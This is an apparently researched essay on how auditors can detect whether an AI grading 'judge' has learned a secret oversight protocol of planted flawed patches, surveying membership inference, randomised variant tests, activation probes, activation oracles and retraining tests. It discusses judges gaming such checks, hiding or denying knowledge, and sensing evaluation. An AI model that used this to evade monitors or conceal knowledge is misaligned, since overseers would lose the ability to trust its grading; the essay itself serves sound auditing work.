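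The type of text mattered much more than the stage of training. The more effective tests had an average AUC of 0.88 to 0.90 on two sets based on purpose-built school maths problems, but only 0.61 on maths questions from a forum and 0.57 on maths from the web. Repetition doesn't explain the difference, because the AUC for ordinary web pages was only 0.62 even though they appeared nine times on average. A protocol copied from a public wiki is probably more like those web pages than the maths problems.

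A test with an AUC of 0.68 provides little evidence about a single document. If the scores for training texts and other texts follow bell curves of equal width, the test will detect about 16% of training texts at a false-positive rate of 5%. If an auditor initially estimates a 30% chance that the protocol was in the training data, a positive result would raise that estimate to 58% and a negative one would lower it only to 27%.

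None of these experiments tested a judge. The scores don't depend on the model's job, but a developer may have trained a judge heavily on grading records, and the experiments don't show how that would affect the scores.

### Fine-tuned models and models that show only text

Membership inference works better on text from fine-tuning, because the dataset is smaller, the model often goes through it several times, and the original model is a natural reference. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the fine-tuned and original models' losses over short runs of tokens, counting each run as one vote for or against membership. Averaged over eleven datasets, the method achieved an AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best existing method, and detected 14.6% of training texts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

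Chen and colleagues used votes because a few words can dominate an average. Fine-tuning greatly reduces the loss on words that are common throughout the dataset, even in texts the model wasn't trained on. If a developer fine-tuned a judge on grading records, for instance, the loss on "patch" and "verdict" would fall in any document about grading, including decoys.

If the method performed as well on a judge, a positive result would raise a 30% estimate to 86%. A negative result would lower the 30% estimate only to 27%, because the test would miss most texts that were in the training data.

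An auditor who sees only the judge's text output can use a method by Hallinan and colleagues that resembles a completion probe. The auditor has the model write many continuations of the document's opening and gives each a coverage score, the share of the true ending's words that lie in a run of at least *L* words also found in the continuation. The auditor can then compare the highest score with a threshold.

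Suppose *L* is 3 and the judge ends the sentence about withdrawal with "more than 5 of 50 planted items". The run "of 50 planted items" covers four of the seven words in the true ending, so coverage is 57% even though the judge gave the wrong limit.

On WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles, the method had an AUC of 0.62 to 0.64 for three versions of GPT-3.5. An earlier text-only method, which has the model pick the original passage from among paraphrases, scored 0.54 and 0.55 on two of those versions. Newer models such as GPT-4o were harder to test.

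### When the texts differ in date or style

Results on WikiMIA need particular caution. WikiMIA treats articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after the start of 2023 as unseen. This is a sensible way to find text that an older model can't have trained on, but it means that the two groups also differ in subject and wording. For example, a reader can tell from the content alone that an article about a 2023 referendum belongs to the later group.

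Das, Zhang and Tramèr demonstrated the problem in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) by training a simple classifier on the words in the articles, without access to any language model. According to Wang and colleagues, the classifier identified 94.7% of the supposed training texts at a false-positive rate of 5%, far better than the best test proposed on the benchmark. A membership test could therefore do well on WikiMIA by detecting old articles. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge the flaw in a footnote, but say that few other benchmarks work for models whose training data is secret.

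Duan and colleagues had earlier tried to avoid the problem in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) by comparing training data with held-out text from the same collection. The tests often did barely better than guessing. The comparison was still imperfect because the researchers had removed held-out texts that overlapped with the training data, which made the remaining ones slightly unusual. Wang and colleagues cite a later finding that a classifier using only word counts could separate some of the resulting groups with an AUC of up to 0.86.

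Comparing unmatched texts can make a test look better or worse. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the texts, AUCs moved in both directions, by as much as 0.42. On maths from the web, the AUC for average loss rose by 0.29, while the AUC for the compression-based score fell by 0.31. An auditor therefore can't correct for a poor comparison by subtracting a fixed amount from the AUC.

Very high scores are a reason to check the comparison texts closely. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *G-Drift MIA*, adjusted a model's weights slightly to make a text less probable, then measured how far the model's internal activations moved. They report AUCs from 0.90 to 0.9998. But they had first fine-tuned the models to memorise the training texts, and the unseen texts were either facts from after the model's pretraining or questions paired with false answers. A test could separate true answers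 from false ones without detecting membership. Ranjan and colleagues describe the training and unseen texts as coming from the same distribution, which seems hard to defend.

An auditor could easily repeat this mistake. If the protocol dates from 2024 and the auditor writes the decoys in 2026, the decoys may mention newer models or use newer terms. The auditor can check for this by scoring all the documents with a model that can't have trained on any of them. If the real protocol stands out in those scores too, its high score from the judge reflects the document itself more than the judge's training.

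### Why a high score is not proof

Careful matching reduces the problem, but *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that it can't turn these tests into proof. To show convincingly that a text was in the training data, a tester has to show that the result would be unlikely if the model hadn't been trained on it. The relevant false-positive rate is the share of training runs without the text that would produce a model whose score passes the threshold. Measuring it would mean repeatedly retraining the model without the text, and an outsider has neither the data nor the money for that.

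The usual substitute is to run the test on other texts the model hasn't trained on. Zhang and colleagues object that this measures a different quantity. Suppose that half of all training runs without the protocol would produce a judge with a loss of 0 on it and the other half a judge with a loss of 1, while every other unseen text always gets a loss of 1. An auditor who treats any loss below 0.5 as a sign of membership would wrongly flag the protocol in half of those runs, but a check on the other texts would show no false positives.

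That example is deliberately extreme, and a judge's loss on a real document is unlikely to vary so much between training runs. The objection still means nobody can reliably estimate the risk. This matters most in a dispute, such as a copyright case. An auditor deciding whether to investigate further can use weaker evidence, as long as they don't report an estimated error rate as though it were a guarantee.

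Similar documents cause a related problem. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often mistake unseen examples for training data when they closely resemble a training example. They imagine a developer who answers an auditor's accusation by showing how badly the test performs on such examples. If the judge had trained on a published scheme much like Alder, its developer could reasonably raise the same objection.

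### Testing a whole set of documents

Evidence that is weak for one document can be strong when combined across many. *LLM Dataset Inference*, a 2024 paper by Maini and colleagues, proposes testing a whole collection at once. The auditor gathers the suspect documents and a similar set that the model can't have trained on, then calculates several membership scores for each document. The auditor trains a classifier on half of each set to tell the two sets apart from those scores, then checks whether it can also tell the remaining halves apart.

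With 100 independent documents of each kind, guessing would give an AUC within about 0.08 of 0.5 in 95% of cases, so a result of 0.6 would be unlikely to arise by chance. With 10 of each, the margin is about 0.26, so a result of 0.6 could easily be chance. The test could suit a developer that suspects its entire archive of oversight documents leaked. It is much less useful for a single two-page protocol, because splitting the protocol into paragraphs gives more scores, but those scores aren't independent.

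The comparison set is again the weak point. Maini and colleagues suggest using unpublished drafts, since an author has plenty of them and a model can't have trained on them. Zhang and colleagues reply that a finished text is usually more polished than its drafts, so a model may assign the finished text a higher probability even without having trained on it.

They also point out that publishing a text changes what other people write. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model whose developer had removed every excerpt of her books from its training data would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because it would have trained on reviews, news and encyclopaedia articles about Harry Potter.

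### Choosing one of 200 variants at random

Zhang and colleagues also describe a test whose false-positive rate the auditor can calculate. It requires the protocol's authors to make a random choice before they publish or circulate the document.

Suppose the authors are willing to plant anything from one item in 16 to one in 25, which gives 10 options. They are also willing to withdraw a judge that makes more than 3 errors in a fixed number of planted items, and any number from 41 to 60 would do, which gives 20 options. Combining these gives 200 versions of the protocol. A random number generator picks one item in 23 and a limit of 3 errors in 47 planted items. The authors use that version and keep the other 199 private. Later, the auditor calculates the judge's average loss on each of the 200 versions and ranks them from lowest to highest.

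If the judge had no information about which version the authors chose, its ranking can't depend on that choice. At most one of the 200 versions can have rank 1 (none if versions tie for first and the auditor counts ties against the test), so the chance that the authors picked it is at most 1 in 200, or *p* = 0.005. More generally, the false-positive rate for a rank of *k* or better among *n* versions is at most *k*/*n*, so a rank of 10 among 200 gives *p* = 0.05.

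This holds however the judge behaves. If the judge is biased towards one version for no good reason, there is still only a 1 in 200 chance that the random draw picked that version. The shared wording doesn't affect the result either, because it is the same in all 200 documents. A canary string's random digits allow the same kind of test.

The authors have to meet several conditions:

- Every version must be one they would really use, and each must be equally likely to be picked.
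- They must record the full list and the draw when they make it, preferably with someone outside the team, so that nobody can accuse them of choosing the alternatives later.
- The other 199 versions must stay out of drafts, emails and anything else that might become training data.
- The auditor must decide how to calculate the score before seeing any ranks. Trying five different scores and reporting the best could raise the false-positive rate to 2.5%.

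Testing many judges raises the same problem. If 20 judges had never trained on anything about the protocol, there would be almost a 10% chance that at least one of them ranked the real version first.

The calculation limits false positives but doesn't guarantee that the test will detect a leak. A judge may assign a higher probability to round numbers such as one in 20, whatever it was trained on, and one exposure to "23" might not be enough to overcome that. Subtracting a reference model's loss on each version should help. If judges trained on the protocol ranked the real version first 20% of the time, a first place would raise the estimated probability of a leak from 30% to about 94%, but any other rank would lower it only to about 26%.

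The test can't be applied to a protocol that already exists. The original example uses one in 20 and 3 in 50 because those were convenient numbers. An auditor could write 199 alternatives today, but "one in 17" never had an equal chance of being chosen, and a judge might well prefer the real version without having trained on it. The only remedy is to draw new numbers when the protocol is next revised, which will help with judges trained after that.

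If the auditor ran the test through a company's servers and the logs later became training data, a future judge would have trained on all 200 versions, and the ranking would lose much of its power.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in an author's choice of words. Researchers can detect a watermark when as little as 5% of a model's training text carries it, but a two-page document would make up far less than 5% of a judge's training data.

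### Membership and the judge's knowledge

The randomised test detects different things depending on which details the authors vary. If they vary a meaningless serial number that nobody would repeat, a first-place rank suggests that the document or a copy of it was in the training data. If they vary the rules, the judge could also have learned the right numbers from a forum comment. Detecting the comment is a fault for someone trying to prove copyright infringement, because the comment isn't their text, but it helps a developer who is worried about judges gaming the check.

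Varying the rules adds a source of error. If the developer trains the judge on grading records that show one item in 23 was planted, the judge might favour "23" even if no text about the protocol has leaked. The developer would still want to know that, but searching for a leaked document would not reveal the cause.

The other tests mostly depend on exact wording, but *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a paraphrase can preserve sensitive information without matching the original text. A judge that had learned every rule from summaries might therefore have an unremarkable average loss on the protocol, and the auditor would correctly conclude that the document wasn't in the training data. Even the randomised test would miss the judge's knowledge if the summaries left out the numbers.

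A positive result doesn't mean that a model can recite the text, either. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 examples that their test most strongly identified as training data for a 140-million-parameter model, and 713 of them were in the training data. Extracting even the easiest of those 713 would have taken about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of one exact completion. After a positive result, the auditor still has to ask the judge about the rules.

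Some writers have sued OpenAI, alleging that it trained on their books, and cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise the books as evidence. Zhang and colleagues reply that the model could have learned enough to do this from other pages about the books, such as their Wikipedia entries. That weakens the claim that the books were in the training data, but a judge that could summarise Alder from other people's accounts of it would still have the knowledge that the developer was trying to withhold.

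## Reading the model's internal activations for signs of knowledge

A judge can know Alder's rules and still deny knowing them, fail to complete the document and assign an ordinary loss to the document's text. An auditor who has the judge's weights can also look for the knowledge in its *activations*, the numbers the judge computes while producing an answer. Unlike the weights, the activations change with the text the judge is processing.

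Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The largest model in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), a study of the Polish Bielik models, has 50 layers and 4,096 activations in each list, so a 20-token question produces about four million activations. Researchers often look for patterns in them by training a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, on the activations from one layer. The experiments below used models that answer questions or play word games, so applying their results to judges is again an inference.

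### Building a linear probe

The auditor needs examples of checking schemes the judge knows and ones it can't know. Published schemes that the judge describes correctly can serve as the first group, and decoys as the second. The auditor puts each name into the same question, such as "What do you know about the Alder protocol?", and records the judge's activations at one layer, usually at the last token of the name or of the question.

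The simplest probe averages the activations of each group and subtracts one average from the other:

*w* = (average for known schemes − average for decoys) / length of that difference

A new item with activations *h* then gets the score

*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

If the auditor uses several tokens, they average the tokens' scores.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for known schemes and (1, 2) for decoys. The difference is (2, −1) and its length is about 2.24, so *w* is about (0.894, −0.447). The average known scheme scores 2.24 and the average decoy scores 0, so the halfway point is 1.12. If the judge's activations for Alder were (2, 1), the score would be 1.34, slightly closer to the known schemes' average than to the decoys'.

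Another common method, logistic regression, adjusts *w* directly to separate the two groups. With 4,096 numbers per example, it can perfectly separate almost any 200 training examples, even if the labels are random. The auditor therefore has to test the probe on schemes it didn't train on.

Choosing the layer with the best score can also produce a good result by luck. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels on 84 names and still picked the best layer, one shuffle in 20 reached an AUC of at least 0.70 to 0.74. An auditor with a similar number of examples should choose the layer on one set of schemes and measure the AUC on another. They can then score Alder alongside fresh decoys and see where it ranks.

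### Familiar names and known facts

Models seem to represent whether they recognise a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they found features that were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones, whatever the type of name. One unknown-name feature responded to the misspelt "Michael Joordan".

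The features also affected behaviour. When the researchers artificially strengthened the unknown-name feature, the smaller chat model refused nearly all their questions about unfamiliar names and one about a famous basketball player.

Brzezinka's results show that a model's recognition of a name can be weak evidence that it knows about the person or thing named. For each of four types of name, the study compared 42 famous names with 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones. A linear probe separated the famous names from the invented ones with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00, even in the smallest model. But that model gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest model gave them about only 19. More lenient marking raised those figures to 6 and 33. Attempts to tell the models' correct answers from their false ones gave inconsistent results.

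A high score for Alder could therefore mean only that the judge has often seen the name, or the word for the tree, without knowing the limit of 3 errors in 50. The decoys should be other tree names, such as Hazel and Rowan, with about the same number of tokens, because name length alone separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUC of up to 0.68. The wording of the question should also stay the same. Probes transferred less well between people and cities when the questions began differently, and using one wording for both removed most of the problem.

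A low score is also weak evidence, because a protocol that leaked on one page would be far more obscure than the names these probes usually train on. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,200 real Polish names, grouped by how often people viewed their Wikipedia pages, and 240 invented ones. In models with substantial Polish training, the probe's score rose with page views (average correlations of 0.28 to 0.57). In the other models, the correlation was at most 0.11, though the probe still separated real names from invented ones.

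Bielik's largest model answered correctly 6% of the time for the least-viewed tenth of names and 68% for the most-viewed tenth. An auditor should therefore train the probe on little-known schemes, ideally ones the judge knows from only a few documents. A probe trained only on famous schemes may misclassify an obscure protocol the judge knows as a decoy.

### Correct answers that a model doesn't give

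A probe can also test for a particular fact. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured knowledge by checking whether a model scores right answers above wrong ones:

*K* = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

They calculated *K* with several scores. Some used only token probabilities, either of producing the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether it was correct. The remaining score came from a linear probe of the model's activations after it had read the question and a proposed answer.

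One question was which company made the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. The two right answers and four wrong ones formed eight pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of producing them put the right answer first in three pairs, and asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five. The probe did so in all eight, though the model had never produced the expected answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts.

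The full test covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe gave a higher average *K* than any score based on token probabilities, for every model and type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 7.2% of questions, the model never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the expected one a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked right answers above all the wrong ones.

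The right answers in the probe's training examples were the models' own default answers. If the probe had learned only to recognise answers the model was likely to give, instead of correct ones, it should therefore have ranked an answer the model never gave near the bottom. The researchers also kept the facts in the test questions out of the probe's training, so the knowledge couldn't have come from the probe.

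For a judge, this method works well with the randomised test, in which one of 200 versions of the protocol is drawn at random. The auditor could train a probe on right and wrong statements about published schemes, then use it to score each of the 200 versions instead of calculating the judge's loss on them. If the judge had no knowledge of which version was drawn, the chance of that version ranking first would still be at most 1 in 200. This would test whether the judge knows the protocol's numbers, regardless of whether it recognises "Alder".

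The combination is untested, and a probe that can rank candidate answers about people's spouses may be worse at ranking candidate error limits. The auditor should first ask the judge whether each version is true and compare the probabilities it assigns to "True". In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, this was the best scoring method that didn't use activations, and it largely explains why Llama's gap was so small.

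### Probes for a sense of being tested

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, also trained probes to detect whether Llama 3.3 70B represents its situation as a test. Their most useful training examples were pairs of short conversations asking whether the model was undergoing an evaluation, identical except that one answered yes and the other no. The probe's direction was the difference between the average activations for the yes and no conversations.

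The researchers then averaged the probe's score over all the tokens in new prompts, some from tests and others typical of real use. The AUC was 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random probes and 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. A probe trained on yes and no answers without any mention of testing scored 0.682, so some of the signal probably came from the answers. The researchers also chose the best of 80 layers using the same prompts they used to calculate the reported result, which probably makes 0.816 a little too high.

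They then applied the probe to prompts from safety evaluations. It classified all the prompts from an insider trading evaluation as tests, along with 94% of those from one on deliberate underperformance, but only 37% of those from one on lying. It also raised false alarms, such as when real users asked maths questions that looked like benchmark problems.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), repeated the method on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They report that the signal grows with model size as a power law. But they measured the signal as the distance of the AUC from 0.5 in either direction, so a probe that was usually wrong counted as much as one that was usually right. They also left out the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, citing anomalous results and earlier findings of benchmark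 contamination. The power law is therefore less certain than the paper's title suggests.

Even a perfect probe of this kind wouldn't show that a judge knows Alder, since a judge can suspect a test without knowing its rules. The auditor could instead train a probe to separate planted patches from ordinary ones, which is closer to testing recognition. But if planted patches are simpler or tidier, any capable model's activations will reflect that. The result would be interesting only if the probe did better on the judge than on a similar model that had never encountered the protocol.

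### Reading words from the middle of a model

The logit lens and sparse autoencoders can suggest what a model is representing even when the auditor has no particular answer in mind. Unlike linear probes, they don't need labelled examples of what the auditor is looking for.

A model multiplies its last layer's activations by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The *logit lens* applies the same steps to the activations at an earlier layer. If a model is suppressing a word, the word may have a high probability at an earlier layer and a low one at the last.

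A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a list of activations as a sum:

*h* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each *a* is the strength of that feature in the current text. Researchers train the autoencoder to reproduce the activations accurately while keeping most strengths at zero. They then look at the text that activates a feature to work out what it represents.

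*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on an early set of Taboo models, which give hints about a secret word without saying it. The researchers trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each with a different word. They averaged the logit lens probabilities at layer 32 over each response's tokens and took the most probable word the model hadn't written. With the autoencoder, they took the feature with the highest average activation.

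The results, in per cent, were as follows:

| Method | Correct guesses over all responses | Models whose word it found in at least one of ten responses |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0 | 0 |
| Logit lens, top word | 16.5 | 35 |
| Sparse autoencoder, top feature | 12 | 35 |
| Logit lens, top five words | 35 | 75 |
| Sparse autoencoder, top five features | 35 | 55 |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 54.5 | 95 |

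Both methods found words the models wouldn't output, but another model could do better given only the hints. The researchers chose layer 32 because the secret words often appeared there, and they had a list matching features to words. An auditor looking for an unknown secret wouldn't have that help.

A protocol is also harder to find in a model's activations than a common noun. The auditor could have the judge read "Alder withdraws a judge that is wrong on more than" and use the logit lens to see whether "3" becomes probable at a middle layer. But a model might predict a small number after that phrase whether or not it has learned the protocol, so the auditor would also have to test decoys with other limits.

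### The traces of narrow training

The way the researchers trained the models may also have inflated these results. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models, each given extra training on one narrow subject, including six Taboo models. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of unrelated text, then averaged the difference between the two sets of activations at each of the first five tokens.

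Those differences revealed what the extra training was about. When the researchers converted them into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the subject, depending on the type of model. Adding the differences back to a model's activations made it write text resembling its training data, even when the request was unrelated. An AI agent given these results and five exchanges with the models identified the general subject for 91% of them, compared with 39% for an agent given 50 exchanges but not the results.

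This probably happened because every training example shared one subject, so the model could improve its predictions by constantly representing that subject. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents' average grades no longer exceeded the level for identifying the subject. They tried this only on models trained to believe false facts, and some of those models learned the facts less well with the added text. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

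The early Taboo models were trained only on games about their secret word. In later versions, 90% of the training data was ordinary chat, and the best established activation-reading method found the word 4% of the time, according to *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025). The closest earlier figure for comparison is 16.5%, from the logit lens. The prompts also changed, from asking for hints to demanding the secret word, so the different training data may explain only part of the drop.

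If a developer has fine-tuned a judge only on grading records, comparing its activations with the original model's could easily reveal that it was trained on grading, which the auditor already knows. The protocol's details would be harder to recover. Even with the readings, the agent earned one of the top two grades, which usually required specific details, for only 30% of models.

This also affects how an auditor checks that a probe works. If the auditor tests the probe on a copy of the judge trained only on a decoy, the probe may detect the constant trace left by that training and so appear far more sensitive than it would be to a leaked page. Mixing the decoy with a large amount of unrelated text makes the check more realistic.

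### Turning activations into sentences

Newer methods train a model to describe activations in words. Karvonen and colleagues' *activation oracle* is a copy of the model under study, trained further to answer questions about activations. The auditor has the judge read a short prompt, copies the resulting activations into the oracle at a row of placeholder tokens, and asks the oracle a question such as "How many errors does this protocol allow?"

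Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples, none of which used activations from models with secrets. Some examples were questions about a model's instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in others the oracle had to predict the words before or after the activations.

On the later Taboo models, the oracle identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for earlier methods. It identified hidden Base64 instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52%, but simple text-only methods did much better on those.

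Their test with invented people is closer to an audit of a judge. The researchers trained models on 500 texts about each of 100 people, including details such as a favourite food. They then gave a model only a sentence with a person's name and asked the oracle about the details. The oracle was right about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The figure was about 5% for an untrained copy of the open models. But when the researchers asked the open models directly, over 80% of the answers were correct.

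If a model isn't hiding anything, asking it works far better. The oracles also guess often and give no confidence level with their answers. Suppose an oracle correctly stated Alder's limit 14% of the time when the judge knew it and 5% of the time when the judge didn't. If the initial estimate that the judge knows the limit were 30%, a correct answer would raise it to about 55%, and a wrong answer would lower it only to 28%.

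*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may also reconstruct the prompt from the activations and answer from that text, rather than from anything the model has inferred or remembered. If the judge's prompt mentions planted items, the oracle mentioning them is not evidence that the judge already knew about them. A prompt containing only the protocol's name avoids this problem.

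An oracle made from the judge starts with the same weights, so it might answer from its own memory of the protocol rather than from the activations. Even then, the auditor would learn that the judge's weights contain the protocol.

An oracle's failure to mention the protocol is harder to interpret, because a concept may be present in the activations without the oracle being able to put it into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) makes this distinction. The wording of the question may also affect the answer. To test whether a model believes it is being evaluated, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks the oracle to choose between "evaluation" and "deployment" in both orders, in case it favours whichever option comes last. An auditor who offers an oracle several error limits should vary their order for the same reason.

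### Knowledge that the prompt doesn't call up

These methods all read what the model is representing at one moment, which is only a small part of what its weights store. While a judge model grades an ordinary patch, its activations may contain nothing about Alder's limit, because nothing in the patch prompts the model to recall it.

Asking the judge about Alder may not help if it refuses to answer. Ferrando and colleagues studied attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Some heads carry facts about a name to where the model gives its answer, and these heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the model's internal feature for unknown names reduced their attention even to names the model knew.

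A judge that has learned to treat Alder as unfamiliar could therefore refuse without retrieving the limit. A probe would then find no sign of the limit during the refusal, even if the judge could use it in another context. The experiment changed the feature artificially, and a model trained to keep a secret may work differently. Still, the auditor should record activations while the judge performs a task that requires the rule, such as continuing a sentence about withdrawal or choosing between possible limits.

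The auditor also needs a comparison model that can't know the protocol, ideally one trained on the same data without it. An older model is a worse comparison because it will also differ from the judge in other ways. The auditor has to train a separate probe for each model by the same procedure, since the same position in the list of activations may represent something different in another model. They can then compare Alder's rank among the decoys in the two models.

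Brzezinka's second study made this kind of comparison for two of the Polish models. The correlations between the probe's score and page views rose from 0.10 and 0.19 to 0.28 and 0.36 after the models' extra Polish training. Since both versions of each model had the same architecture and tokeniser, the training probably caused the increase. If Alder ranked near the top for the judge but not for the comparison model, the auditor would have similar evidence that the judge had learned about it. If it ranked near the top for both, its name or the wording of the questions would be the likelier explanation.

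## Retraining tests and models whose knowledge is set by the experimenter

An auditor who reads a judge's activations can miss a rule that no prompt has called up. An auditor with the weights can also train a copy of the judge on some of the protocol's rules and then ask it about the others. Deeb and Roger (2024) developed this test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* to study *unlearning*, further training intended to remove knowledge from a trained model. Their models answered multiple-choice questions, so applying the test to judges is an extrapolation.

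### Teaching some rules and asking about others

Whatever stops a judge from stating the protocol's rules, such as training to deny knowing them, probably affects all the rules. Teaching the judge to state some of them may therefore make it more likely to state the rest. If it starts stating the rest correctly, and they can't be worked out from the rules it was taught, it must already have known them.

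The example protocol has too few arbitrary details for this test. The auditor could teach the judge the planting rate and ask for the limit, but one correct answer could easily be luck. Suppose instead that Alder sets a separate planting rate for each of 40 kinds of patch, such as changes to login code or to documentation, and that the developer drew each rate at random from one in 15, 20, 25 or 30. The auditor trains a copy of the judge on 30 of the rates and asks four-option questions about the other 10. The auditor then repeats this with three more copies, so that each rate is left out once across the four.

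Suppose the judge gets 9 of the 40 rates right before training, and the copies get 22 right afterwards. Guessing would get 10 right on average, and 22 or more only about once in 20,000 tries. Inference can't explain the gain either, because knowing the rate for login code doesn't help a copy predict the rate for documentation. That is true only if the developer drew each rate independently. If it had used each value exactly ten times, a copy trained on 30 rates could work out which values were left.

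The auditor should run the same procedure on a decoy with 40 rates of its own, in case the answers can be guessed from the questions. Afterwards, the auditor should delete the copies trained on Alder, since each has now learned most of the protocol.

### Hidden knowledge in unlearned models

Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods, mainly to Llama 3 8B. They divided facts into five groups of 157, retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. The facts included the years of twentieth-century events and answers to exam questions. They measured how much knowledge came back as follows:

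Recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% with every method, so unlearning had mostly hidden the facts without removing them.

To check that retraining wasn't just teaching the answers, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years. A model that had never trained on these people scored 31.2% after retraining, compared with 25% for guessing. The 31.2% was the best score from several training settings, and picking the best would raise even a guesser's score.

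The test's recovery rate was much lower when the model had learned the birth years through fine-tuning. It was below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse, though they tried only one set of fine-tuned facts.

They also built a harder case, in which a model hid some people's birth years but still gave other people's. They first taught it all the birth years while keeping the later half of its layers fixed. They then trained only the later half to hide the chosen birth years, which left the knowledge in the earlier half. Retraining raised the model's accuracy on the hidden birth years from 35% to 83%.

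A judge that knows the protocol could still pass the test if it hides each rule in a different part of the network, because learning to state some rules may not bring out the others. Damage to the model can also be mistaken for ignorance. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, most of which had undergone unlearning. Two regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten subjects, while versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little. An auditor should therefore check that the retrained judge can still grade ordinary patches.

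Supplying the first few words of an answer can sometimes recover knowledge that seems to require retraining. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), an unlearned model failed to name an invented author when asked directly. When the researchers supplied the answer up to where the name belonged, the model gave the right name about 90% of the time. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the form of the answer. Prefilling the judge's reply takes much less compute than retraining it, so the auditor should try that first.

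### Models that never learned the subject

To see how real ignorance differs from hidden knowledge, researchers have trained models without the relevant text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on unfiltered data and others on data from which they had removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter dropped any document containing at least two of about 6,200 listed terms, which removed 8% to 9% of the documents. Average scores on general tests fell by only about half a percentage point.

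The researchers then tested the models on the removed subject, using questions with four possible answers:

| Test | Unfiltered | Strictest filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sees all four options | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| Model scores each answer separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% |

The filtered model did no better than guessing when it couldn't compare the options. Its higher score on the other test probably came partly from clues in the wording. Three other models answered 50% to 55% of the original questions correctly from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues removed every question that all three got right this way, but some clues probably remained. They also checked whether the filtered model was just less used to multiple-choice questions. Extra practice with the format raised the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model by about 2 points each, so unfamiliarity with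 the format didn't explain the gap.

The researchers also applied *circuit breaking*, which disrupts a finished model's processing of a chosen subject, to some of the unfiltered models. On ordinary questions, it worked about as well as filtering. But after further training on unrelated Wikipedia text, the circuit-broken models quickly regained the knowledge, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The Wikipedia text couldn't have taught the answers, so the circuit-broken models must have had hidden knowledge of them all along.

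An auditor could use the same procedure without disclosing any of the protocol, by training a copy of the judge on unrelated text and asking about Alder again. Honesty training on unrelated examples similarly brought out facts that the censored Qwen3 models had withheld. A developer could also restore a judge's suppressed knowledge by accident, for example by fine-tuning it on new grading records.

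*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a looser standard for erasure. It classes knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can recover it, and as erased if it can't be recovered without further training. By that definition, the knowledge counts as erased in many of Deeb and Roger's models, even though it was still in their weights. A developer that plans to keep training its judge needs the stricter standard, because further training can restore knowledge that is erased only in this looser sense.

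O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens, over ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. We can infer little from this about how a judge would respond to training on a protocol, because learning a branch of biology takes a lot of text, while almost any judge could learn Alder's three rules in a few steps, whether or not it had seen them before.

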